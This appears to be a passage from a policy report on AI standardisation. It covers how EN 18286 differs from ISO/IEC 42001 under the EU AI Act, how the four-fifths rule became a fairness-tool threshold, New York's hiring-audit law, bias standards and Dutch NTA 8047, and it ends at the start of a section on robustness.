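Another objection was that the ISO standards leave too much open. According to the JRC, a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. That rules out ISO/IEC 23894, which CEN-CENELEC had already adopted as a voluntary European text. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but many of its AI-specific measures are in a list of controls from which each organisation chooses. In a commentary on the draft of EN 18286 (*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith explains that a standard for the AI Act may not leave such choices to the provider. Two companies can both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with different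 controls in place, so a regulator who had to presume that both complied would not know which controls either had used.

The Commission's AI Office had come to a similar view by May 2024, when, according to Smith, it indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final Act. Both judgments compare the standard with a legal text, so neither is evidence that companies certified under it build less safe systems than others. The case for a separate standard depends instead on the Act having a different purpose, which readers can check by reading the two documents.

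### New definitions of "quality" and "risk"

ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European standard that went out for comment that October, changes this to a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". According to a source note, the drafters removed "degree of" and "inherent" and added "regulatory".

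Without "degree", quality is no longer a scale for ranking products, and a system either has it or does not. With "regulatory", customers' wishes no longer count. An employer might think a hiring program is poor because it is slow and awkward to use, but under the new definition neither fault counts against its quality unless the law requires something better. The new definition also has a benefit, according to Naderi and colleagues, because it makes the person affected by a system part of what quality means.

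The draft also narrows the word "requirement". ISO's standard text for management systems defines it as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". The draft changes this to "stated and obligatory". Its source note lists the removal of "generally implied" but not the change from "or" to "and", which is the larger change. A promise in a sales contract is stated, but the provider might have had no legal obligation to make it, so it would no longer clearly count as a requirement.

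The drafters took their concept of risk from product safety. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as the AI Act and ISO/IEC Guide 51 do, and it credits Guide 51 for its definition of "hazard". The draft's definition of "risk control" comes from another ISO/IEC guide, written for medical devices. So Europe replaced one ISO concept of risk with another that ISO and IEC had developed for products that can injure people.

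The draft adds violations of rights to the harms in Guide 51 and lists what a provider must consider when judging their severity, including how many people are affected, whether they are children, and whether the damage can be repaired. This partly provides the guidance that Pouget and Zuhdi found missing from risk management standards, but the draft does not specify how severe a violation a provider may accept.

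Clause 6.1 of the draft still uses "risk" in a sense close to that of ISO 31000. It deals with risks to the working of the quality management system itself, such as a shortage of trained staff. A note warns readers not to confuse these with the risks of the AI system in clause 8.1. The warning is useful because the draft's single definition of risk fits only clause 8.1.

In the 2026 interview *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have*, Willy Tadema, a Dutch government adviser who works on European AI standards, says that the published standard, EN 18286, keeps the two main changes. She says that quality in the standard means compliance with the AI Act and that risk means harm to people and groups. In her experience, the hardest part for organisations used to ISO 31000 is that product safety law does not let them weigh such harm against their own appetite for risk.

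### The standards clause by clause

The table compares some of the duties in Article 17 with the older standards. The middle columns follow a comparison by Naderi and colleagues. The last column gives the clauses of the October 2025 draft, which may be numbered differently in the published text.

| Duty under Article 17 | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No match | No match | 4.4 |
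| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | General rules on making products | Requirements for processes; selectable controls | 8.3, 8.4 |
| Data management | No match | Selectable controls | 8.5 |
| Monitoring after sale | No match | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | 9.4 |
| Reporting serious incidents | No match | No match | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities | No match | No match | 7.3 |

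ISO/IEC 42001's control on communicating incidents covers telling users about them. The draft requires a provider to notify the authorities, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. A company that relied on the similar heading could be well prepared to inform its customers but still have no way to meet the legal deadline.

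The largest difference is in the clause on AI system realization in the published EN 18286. It has requirements for each stage of a system's life, for data, for systems that continue to learn after release, and for the product's technical file and instructions. Tadema points out that an annex to the standard pairs this entire clause with one much narrower subclause of ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO standard covers some of the same topics in its selectable controls, but in EN 18286 the requirements are binding.

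CEN-CENELEC's draft had paired its clause 8, then called "Product realization", with the whole of clause 8 in ISO/IEC 42001, called "Operation", although their contents did not match. The draft also paired its clause on communication, which covers regulators, with an ISO 9001 clause on communication with customers. The published version narrows the match for AI system realization, which gives companies a better idea of how much work remains.

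Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap elsewhere as high, covering management responsibility, planning, support, documentation and performance evaluation, though the scope of the two systems follows a different logic. The draft takes one ISO/IEC 42001 subclause, on documenting failures, unchanged and adapts several others. Its notes identify these and explain that the policy and objectives in the borrowed clauses now serve a regulatory purpose. A rule that top managers must set objectives can therefore stay much the same while the objectives change. Few of the borrowings in NIST's framework are documented as clearly.

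### A hiring program with an ISO certificate

Suppose a software company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classifies such programs as high-risk. Employers use this one for 200,000 applications a year. After an update, it starts marking down people with employment gaps, and as a result 2,000 suitable applicants a year are no longer shortlisted.

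The company estimates a 5% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost €400,000, so its expected annual loss is €20,000. Correcting the fault would cost €60,000, so if the company looks only at its finances, it will leave the fault alone. Under the definition in the draft of EN 18286, the relevant probability is instead the chance that an applicant suffers harm, which is 2,000 in 200,000, or 1%. Severity depends on what happens to those 2,000 people, most of whom will never learn why they were rejected or have a chance to object.

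ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the company to reason in the first way. Its impact assessment should identify the 2,000 applicants, and a responsible company would fix the program. But a customer cannot tell from the certificate how the company weighed them. The standard also leaves open most of the questions that the AI Act raises about this product, including the following.

| Articles of the AI Act | Question about the hiring program |
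|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Has the company found the foreseeable ways in which the program can harm applicants, and tested its remedies? |
| 10, data | Do the training data represent the people who will apply? |
| 12, record-keeping | Do the logs show enough to trace a wrongful rejection? |
| 13, transparency | Do the instructions tell employers when the rankings are unreliable? |
| 14, human oversight | Can a recruiter notice a bad ranking and overrule it? |
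| 15, accuracy and robustness | What error rate is acceptable for this use, and does the program meet it? |
| 72 and 73, duties after sale | Would the company discover the lost applicants and report the incident in time? |

The company's ISO records may help it answer several questions. If it selected the data controls, for instance, it probably knows where its training data came from. But an auditor's finding that the company manages data properly does not show that these data suit this program. Tadema sees organisations mistake good governance and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for compliance. To comply, they must be able to show evidence for a specific system.

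EN 18286 would make a company examine more closely what it tests. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes its definition of validation from the international vocabulary of measurement. Verification shows that something meets its specification, while validation also checks whether the specification is adequate for the intended purpose. The vocabulary's example is a method for measuring nitrogen in water that a laboratory wants to use on human blood serum. Similarly, a program for choosing whom to interview might predict past hiring decisions with 95% accuracy, as specified, and still choose poorly if those decisions were bad.

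The draft is less firm about consulting the people affected. One of its examples calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to recruit or manage workers. But the provision it illustrates says only that a provider "should consider" consultation. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so the hiring company could follow every requirement in the draft without consulting any job applicants.

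According to Smith, providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance under a procedure called internal control, while certain biometric systems can need assessment by an independent body. Hiring programs fall under internal control, so no outside assessor has to check for the omission. The ISO certificate may then be the only independent assessment an employer sees, which makes it more important to know what the auditor examined.

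### What the presumption covers

Following EN 18286 gives a provider only part of the legal protection it needs. An annex to the CEN-CENELEC draft lists the provisions the standard is meant to cover: all the points of Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. The annex lists the risk management point of Article 17(1) as covered only if the provider also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. It marks Article 17(2), on adapting the duties to the provider's size, as not covered.

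The standard would therefore give the hiring company a presumption that its quality management system is adequate, but not that its data, human oversight or accuracy meet the Act. JTC 21 is writing separate standards for risk management, data, logging, transparency and oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. Naderi and colleagues still listed all of them as drafts in July 2026. Until the Commission cites a standard for one of these subjects, a provider must justify its own methods for it.

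There was also some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity would cover Article 17, because the European Commission's 2025 request gave the range as Articles 9 to 15. Smith, writing while EN 18286 was a draft, said only that compliance would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The Commission has since cited the standard, and CEN-CENELEC presents Article 17 as the standard's main subject.

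The draft requires numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting test results, but lets the provider choose them. The JRC had accepted that a general standard might have to leave this choice open. It wanted the separate accuracy standard to provide a way to show that the chosen measure and threshold are appropriate. If that standard turns out vague, the hiring company could meet EN 18286 with a threshold its program was certain to pass.

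### From the request to the Official Journal

The dates below come from CEN-CENELEC, iTeh, Digital Policy Alert, Smith and Naderi and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the coming AI Act |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| October 2024 | The project for EN 18286 wins approval |
| January 2025 | The Commission amends its request to fit the final Act |
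| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt faster procedures; countries begin to comment on the draft of EN 18286 |
| June 2026 | The formal vote on EN 18286 closes |
| July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC adopts EN 18286 and announces its publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation in the Official Journal takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

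A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which countries vote and comment, and then a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC explained that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. This saves months, but a fault that someone has already pointed out could gain legal force and remain in the standard until JTC 21 finishes a revision.

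EN 18286 appears not to have skipped the formal vote. iTeh's catalogue entry records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and Naderi and colleagues refer to a final draft, which comes after the enquiry. Tadema says nearly 400 experts contributed and the drafters dealt with more than 4,000 comments by consensus. The temptation to skip the vote will be greater for the standards that were further behind.

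The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The first date has moved back by 16 months and the second by 12. Under the original timetable, the hiring company would have had EN 18286 for only a few days before its duties began, and the Commission would not yet have cited the standard.

### The case for the international text

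Supporters of international standards can reasonably ask whether a separate European standard was worth the trouble. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that companies that sell worldwide prefer international standards to regional ones because the same rules then apply to competitors in different markets. According to an article in the policy magazine The European Files, aligning European and international standards also lowers trade barriers and avoids duplicated work. A provider that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system must now build a second one or extend the first, and small companies will feel the cost most.

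The extension should be manageable for a company already certified. Naderi and colleagues think a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system supplies the management part of EN 18286 with little difficulty, which leaves the work on individual products. BSI sells standards, training and certification, so it has an interest in companies wanting both standards. But Tadema, who works for the Dutch government, also calls the two standards complementary and says an existing system gives a company a head start. Much of the remaining work comes from the Act, and companies would have to do it whichever management standard Europe had chosen.

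For the same reason, the trade argument is weaker than it looks. A standard shared by many countries saves effort when they all want to know the same thing about a system. If the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, providers would have saved money mainly because the law would have presumed compliance that nobody had checked.

Adapting the ISO text was a more serious alternative. According to a note in CEN-CENELEC's draft, a harmonised standard can be written from scratch, adopted from an international standard or adapted from one. An adapted ISO/IEC 42001 would have kept the familiar structure, and auditors could have examined both versions together more easily. But JTC 21 would have had to change the meaning of risk, make selectable controls binding and add nearly all of the material on products. The result might have misled readers more than a new standard with a new number, because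 they would have assumed that "the European version of 42001" was much like the original.

The critics have a point about speed, since ISO/IEC 42001 was ready two and a half years before EN 18286. However, EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to appear, so it did not hold up the rest. The JRC attributed the early delays to difficulty agreeing on new projects and their scope. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes later disputes over working methods, participation and governance. Adopting the ISO text for quality management would have removed one project from a crowded programme but left most of these problems in place.

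The new standard, EN 18286, is open to all providers of AI systems, but it defines quality by reference to legal duties that apply mainly to high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues examined how its clauses would apply to the maker of a low-risk system. They judged that about 47% could be assessed as written, 37% would need reinterpretation, and 16% would lose their content. A certificate for the "quality" of such a system would mean almost nothing, because the system would have few legal requirements to fulfil. A country outside the EU that copied EN 18286 without the AI Act would have much the same problem.

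### Logging, where Europe took the ISO text

JTC 21 has been more willing to use international work on logging, the automatic recording of events in a running system. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common logging capabilities and requirements for AI systems. International and European committees have worked on the same text, and CEN-CENELEC is adopting it as a European standard. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final draft stage by June 2026.

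According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification for logging, and a separate European standard, EN 18229-1, supplies the link to the AI Act that can bring a presumption of conformity. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft of EN 18229-1 as covering how a provider uses risk management to choose which events to log, what the instructions must say about logging and which special rules apply to remote biometric identification. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with the rest.

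How a standard refers to another document has legal consequences. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, Smith explains that when a harmonised standard makes another document a binding part of its requirements, that document must also be followed to gain the presumption of conformity. A mention in an annex or a comparison table has no such effect. The draft of EN 18286 deliberately contains no binding references, so its tables comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001 give the ISO standard no legal force.

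Logging requirements move between standards bodies more easily than risk management requirements because people with different aims can use the same record. A time stamp, the software version and the decision it produced can help an engineer repair the hiring program and a rejected applicant's lawyer find out what went wrong. Deciding which events to log is harder. An abstract of ISO/IEC 24970 on StandICT, a website that lists standards, describes the document as "designed to be used with a risk management system", and the kind of system affects which events are logged. If the hiring company used one that follows ISO 31000, it might log every outage that could lose it a customer but keep no record of why the 2,000 applicants disappeared from the shortlists.

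## Fairness: from a principle and an employment rule to bias measurements

Since 1978, US enforcement agencies have used the four-fifths rule to compare how often employers select people from different groups. They wrote the rule to decide which employers to examine more closely. Software developers later made it a pass mark for fairness, and New York City based an audit law on the same calculation. European standards bodies started from ethics charters, which name fairness as a principle, and produced documents about measuring bias.

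### A rule of thumb for enforcement agencies

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied it to Duke Power, which required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. The Court held that a practice can be unlawful without intent to discriminate if it excludes one group more than another and is unrelated to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact, or adverse impact.

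Seven years later the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. An investigator calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. According to EEOC (2024), the agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

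In EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies called the rule a rule of thumb that was "not intended as a legal definition" and that kept their attention on serious discrepancies. They said it did not mean they would tolerate up to 20% discrimination, because unlawful discrimination could exist at any ratio. The ratio only supported an initial inference and gave them a reason to ask for more information.

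The rule also came with exceptions for small and large numbers. The second and fourth cases below are the agencies' own examples.

| Applicants | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each group | 60% and 40% | 0.67 | Fails | Yes |
| 80 white, 20 Black | 20% and 15% | 0.75 | Fails | Yes |
| 10,000 in each group | 60% and 50% | 0.83 | Passes | No |
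| Hypothetical nationwide figures | 96% and 90% | 0.94 | Passes | No |

In the first case, the employer selects 10 of 20 applicants. If it chose them by lottery, it would fail the rule about 66% of the time, because only an even split of five and five passes. In the second case, hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have given Black applicants the higher selection rate, so the agencies would not have acted on these figures alone.

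The third case passes although one group had 1,000 fewer people selected than the other. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, random variation would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 percentage points, and the actual gap is 14 times as large. In the fourth case, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 4% of non-Hispanic whites and 10% of Hispanics. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact despite the ratio of 0.94, because Hispanics were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

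As a first check, the agencies preferred the four-fifths rule to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could produce a gap. The rule was easy to use, and a significance test often fails to confirm even a large, real difference when few people apply. Where an employer made many selections, the agencies recommended a significance test as well.

The rule is often wrong when used alone. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated its error rates and concluded that it would miss many cases of discrimination and often flag fair practices. The error rates depend on the selection rate as well as the number of applicants. With 100 applicants in each group and equal chances for everyone, a process fails the rule about one time in ten if it selects half of the applicants, and about six times in ten if it selects a tenth. Such error rates are tolerable in a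 first screen, where someone looks at other evidence before acting against the employer, but they would be hard to defend in a final test.

### What came after the ratio

Under the Guidelines, an employer whose selection process had an adverse impact was expected to change the process or validate it by showing that it related to the job. The employer could show that test scores predict job performance, that the test covers important parts of the work, or that it measures a trait the work requires. The last is construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach later applied to computer systems. The employer also had to look for alternatives that served its purpose about equally well with less adverse impact.

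Suppose a warehouse uses a lifting test that 80% of men and 40% of women pass. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.5, but the test may be lawful if workers really have to lift such weights and no other test would work as well while excluding fewer women. If they only scan parcels, the employer has no such defence.

A court case has a similar structure. According to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, plaintiffs must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Congress wrote this procedure into Title VII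 in 1991.

The four-fifths rule has little weight even in the first step. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. The parties can also disagree about whom to compare. In a dispute over women firefighters in Brooklyn, the relevant population might be Brooklyn or all of New York City, and the choice could determine whether there is a gap. Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics*, describes a split among federal appeals courts over whether an impact can be too small to matter legally.

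### How software turned the rule into a pass mark

Watkins and colleagues trace the software version to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and other computer scientists, which defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less between the minority's and the majority's rates of a favorable outcome. This definition differs from the 1978 text in several ways. What agencies "generally" accept as evidence becomes a definition, and hiring becomes any decision with a good and a bad outcome. Race, sex and ethnic group become any attribute with two values, although the Guidelines do not apply even to federal age and disability discrimination laws.

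The definition also uses the majority group as the baseline instead of the group with the highest selection rate, which can reverse the result. If an employer selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the ratio under the 1978 rule is 40/60, or 0.67, which indicates adverse impact on the majority. Under the 2015 definition, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, which does not indicate adverse impact.

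In February 2022 Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness tools and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The four tools with public download counts had at least 600,000 downloads in total. Audit-AI, from the hiring software company pymetrics, described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent test in a tutorial on medical spending. Aequitas gave a "pass" if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25, and applied the same range to other measures, including false positive rates.

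A false positive rate is the share of people a system wrongly flags among those it should not flag. If the rates for two groups are 1% and 1.3%, their ratio is 1.3 and the system fails, although the difference is only three people in a thousand. With rates of 40% and 48%, the ratio is 1.2 and the system passes, although the difference is 80 people in a thousand. The agencies wrote their rule for selection rates, and their reasons for it do not explain why 0.8 would be a sensible limit for the ratio of error rates.

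Toolmakers have reasonable answers to some of the criticism. A program can calculate a ratio without giving legal advice, and the agencies wanted a figure that was easy to work out. A developer who sees a ratio of 0.6 before release has good reason to investigate, whatever a court might later decide, and using the ratio to prompt an investigation is close to the rule's original use. But these answers only justify showing the ratio, not labelling it "pass", because a user who sees that label may reasonably stop investigating.

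Some of the faults are easy to fix. Watkins and colleagues suggest comparing every group with the one that has the highest rate and reporting the lowest ratio, which would bring the calculation closer to the 1978 text. A toolmaker could also show the number of people in each group and add a significance test, which would catch the first and third cases in the table above. Watkins and colleagues still want developers to stop calling the metric "disparate impact", because no formula can establish business necessity or find a better alternative.

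They praise Microsoft's Fairlearn for calling its measure a "selection rate ratio" and suggesting no threshold. However, they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none and took 80% from IBM's toolkit. People who must decide whether to release a model want a number, and if a toolmaker offers no other basis for the decision, they may fall into the portability trap themselves by copying a threshold from elsewhere.

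### New York City's impact ratios

New York City adopted the ratio but set no pass mark. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it has applied since July 2023. It covers software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

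*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists what the auditor must calculate, including impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. As in the 1978 rule, each category is compared with the one that has the highest rate (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). But the city sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to validate the tool or look for an alternative. Under the city's law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though the published figure might still help a plaintiff under Title VII.

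The requirement to check combinations improves on the federal rule. In 1979 the EEOC and the other agencies saw no need for it, because they thought a procedure that was fair by race and by sex was unlikely to harm a subgroup. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer selects 60 white men, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 60 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the federal comparison gives ratios of 1. The city's comparison gives a ratio of 0.67 for Black men and white women.

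According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Local Law 144 does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole selection process or part of it. The federal agencies began with the whole process for a job and examined its parts if the whole showed an adverse impact. If recruiters often overrule a tool that favors men, the whole process may have a much better ratio than the tool. Employers can also leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose the omission.

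Many hiring tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, and the old rule doesn't define a ratio for scores. The city uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all candidates. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 500 above the median, so their impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 90 of them belong to one group, the interview rates are 9% and 1%, with a ratio of 0.11. *Local Law 144* (2023) analyzed metrics that the city had proposed for scores and found that they underestimated bias in a range of theoretical examples.

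In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe collecting audits published under the law and building software to automate such audits. The problems they list include the reliability of the data, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself. Both work for Eticas, which sells such audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but little commercial reason to point out the audits' weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

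### The federal agencies turn against the Guidelines

In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how employers could assess adverse impact in AI selection tools. Three years later, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines themselves were unconstitutional. In its view, they expose employers to liability for unequal results alone, which pressures them to make decisions by race. It also objected to the burden of validation, counting 19 to 34 "essential" documentation requirements depending on the type of study. It would instead presume that selection procedures are job-related.

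According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC rescinds 40-year-old guidance*, former EEOC leaders objected that the opinion relied heavily on a Supreme Court justice's concurrence that no other justice had joined, and that the Court had long treated disparate impact rules as compatible with equal protection.

The agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission in this area, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November withdrawing its own version of the Guidelines, taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw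 Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Withdrawal would not remove disparate impact from Title VII, since only Congress can do that, and New York City would keep its ratio. The software would also stay the same unless developers changed it. Those who justify a threshold of 0.8 by citing the EEOC would then be citing a rule the agency had abandoned, and few users would be able to tell from the "pass" on their screens.

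### From charters to bias standards

Ethics charters usually mean more by fairness than equal rates across groups. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, wrote in its 2019 guidelines that people should also be able to contest decisions by AI systems and seek redress. A system could select equal shares of men and women and still be unfair in this sense if rejected applicants could not contest the decision.

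The corresponding ISO/IEC documents are about bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report, describes ways to measure bias in AI systems and AI-assisted decisions. CEN-CENELEC adopted it in December 2023 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, which aims to treat "bias-related vulnerabilities" and covers every stage from data collection to use. The word "vulnerabilities" suggests faults that an engineer can find and fix, but whether an applicant can contest a rejection depends mostly on the organization that uses the system.

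The next document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, describes how to treat unwanted bias in machine learning systems that sort cases into categories (classification) or predict numbers (regression), according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. *Standardised bias?* records its European adoption in 2024. The scope fits a program that sorts applications or scores loan customers. It fits a chatbot less well, because giving men and women different career advice isn't obviously classification or regression.

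Both documents leave an important choice to their users, because measures of bias can conflict. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) defines one such measure, demographic parity, by comparing the selection rates of groups. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job and 25 of 100 in another. A program that selects exactly the qualified people makes no errors, but its selection rates are 50% and 25%. To equalize the rates, the company would have to reject qualified people or accept unqualified ones. It might do so anyway if it had reason to think that the measure of "qualified" was itself biased, but a list of techniques cannot settle whether it should.

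JTC 21 is working on a more demanding document, prEN 18283, which will set requirements for managing bias under the AI Act. The project began in November 2024, and CEN-CENELEC planned a draft for November 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the standard's scope includes bias in data and in the design of algorithms, and bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

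The term "bias" needs qualifying because every classifier has to treat cases differently. A spam filter is useful only because it is biased against spam. But in this scope, the company that makes the system and the organization that uses it decide which biases to reject. If they specify that a hiring program should imitate past decisions, any prejudice in those decisions becomes part of the specification, and only the applicants will object.

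The scope also contains the words "in the context of the AI Act", which could prevent this reading. *Standardised bias?* notes that the Commission's request for standards called for minimizing risks to fundamental rights. A company cannot remove such a risk by specifying it. Much will depend on whether the standard's requirements make companies consider biases they would be content to keep.

In the sixth chapter of a doctoral thesis, Gornet (2025) found that fairness standards narrow fairness to data quality and bias but remain as general as the ethics charters. This is awkward for users, who lose the breadth of a general principle without gaining much of the precision that usually makes up for a technical document's narrow scope.

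If Gornet and Maxwell are right that no standard can certify the absence of discrimination, a committee should probably narrow fairness to what engineers can check, such as whether a data set contains enough older applicants. But this becomes a problem when a harmonised standard attaches legal consequences to the measurement. *Standardising Equality* points out that the AI Act is the first EU law to rely on standards to help companies comply with fundamental rights, and asks how this will change what equality means in practice.

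### Measurement and justification in the Netherlands

Dutch guidance on profiling algorithms separates measurement from legal judgment. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that automatically lowers the scores of women and non-binary candidates, which is direct discrimination. If the variables look neutral, an organization first measures whether the algorithm selects some groups relatively more often. The guide calls that effect an indirect distinction. It becomes indirect discrimination only if there is no objective justification, meaning a weighty reason to use the variable.

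NEN, the Dutch standards body, has combined the two steps in NTA 8047, a technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms for discrimination. According to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026), the agreement is voluntary and meant for government organizations, and people from government, research, civil society and business wrote it. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from the Dutch research organization TNO, describes the agreement's checkpoints as legal, ethical and technical. TNO helped write the agreement and offers to help others apply it.

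Suppose a city uses an algorithm to choose which welfare recipients to check for errors, and the algorithm gives extra weight to frequent changes of address. The city checks 60 of every 1,000 recipients born abroad and 30 of every 1,000 born in the Netherlands. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5. But a fairness tool that treats "not checked" as the favorable outcome would compare the shares not checked, 94% and 97%, get a ratio of 0.97 and report a pass.

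Under the Dutch approach, the city has found an indirect distinction whichever ratio it prefers, and it now has to justify using changes of address. EU equality law requires a legitimate aim and means that are suitable and necessary to achieve it. Preventing wrong payments is a legitimate aim. But if inspectors find errors in 12 of the 60 foreign-born cases (20%) and 12 of the 30 others (40%), the algorithm is sending them disproportionately to foreign-born people whose payments are correct, and the city would struggle to show that the variable is suitable. If both rates were 40%, the city's case would be stronger, but it would still have to ask whether another variable could find as many errors with less effect on one group.

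Employers faced much the same questions under the 1978 Guidelines, which called for evidence of validity and a search for alternatives. The Dutch agreement includes these legal questions in the same document as the measurements, but an official who copies only the formulas will lose the questions, as toolmakers did with the four-fifths rule.

NTA 8047 is only about five months old, and NEN and TNO appear to have published no results from pilots. A pilot would be most informative if it recorded how often an agency changed or dropped an algorithm because its justification failed. The agencies that complete the checkpoints also want to use the algorithms, so they may find their own reasons persuasive.

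## Robustness: a research test of small input changes becomes a standard

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no method for measuring robustness. Machine learning researchers already had one. Many test whether an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gives the same label after a very slight change to the picture. ISO and IEC later wrote a standard on proving properties of this kind, and a Spanish regulator has copied parts of it into guidance on the Act.

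### The formula and a picture of a car

A classifier f takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label f(x), such as "car". It is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. A common choice is the maximum norm, which counts only the biggest change to any single value.

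Suppose the photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 150,528 values. If ε is 8, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the classifier must label the photograph "car" for every combination of changes. With up to 17 options for each value, the number of combinations has about 185,000 digits. That is too many to test one by one, but a mathematical proof can cover them all at once.

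Most people would see no difference between the pictures in the tested region and the original, but many ordinary changes fall outside that region. Rotating the picture by one degree moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by nearly two pixels. Where a dark roof with a value of 40 meets a bright sky with a value of 200, this can change a pixel by 160. Making the picture 10% brighter raises the sky by 20, from 200 to 220. A picture is outside the region if even one value changes by more than the limit, and the test result then gives no information about how the classifier will label it.

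The formula also does not measure accuracy, so a classifier that labels every picture a car passes perfectly. Researchers therefore usually report the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly across the whole region.

### A toy problem

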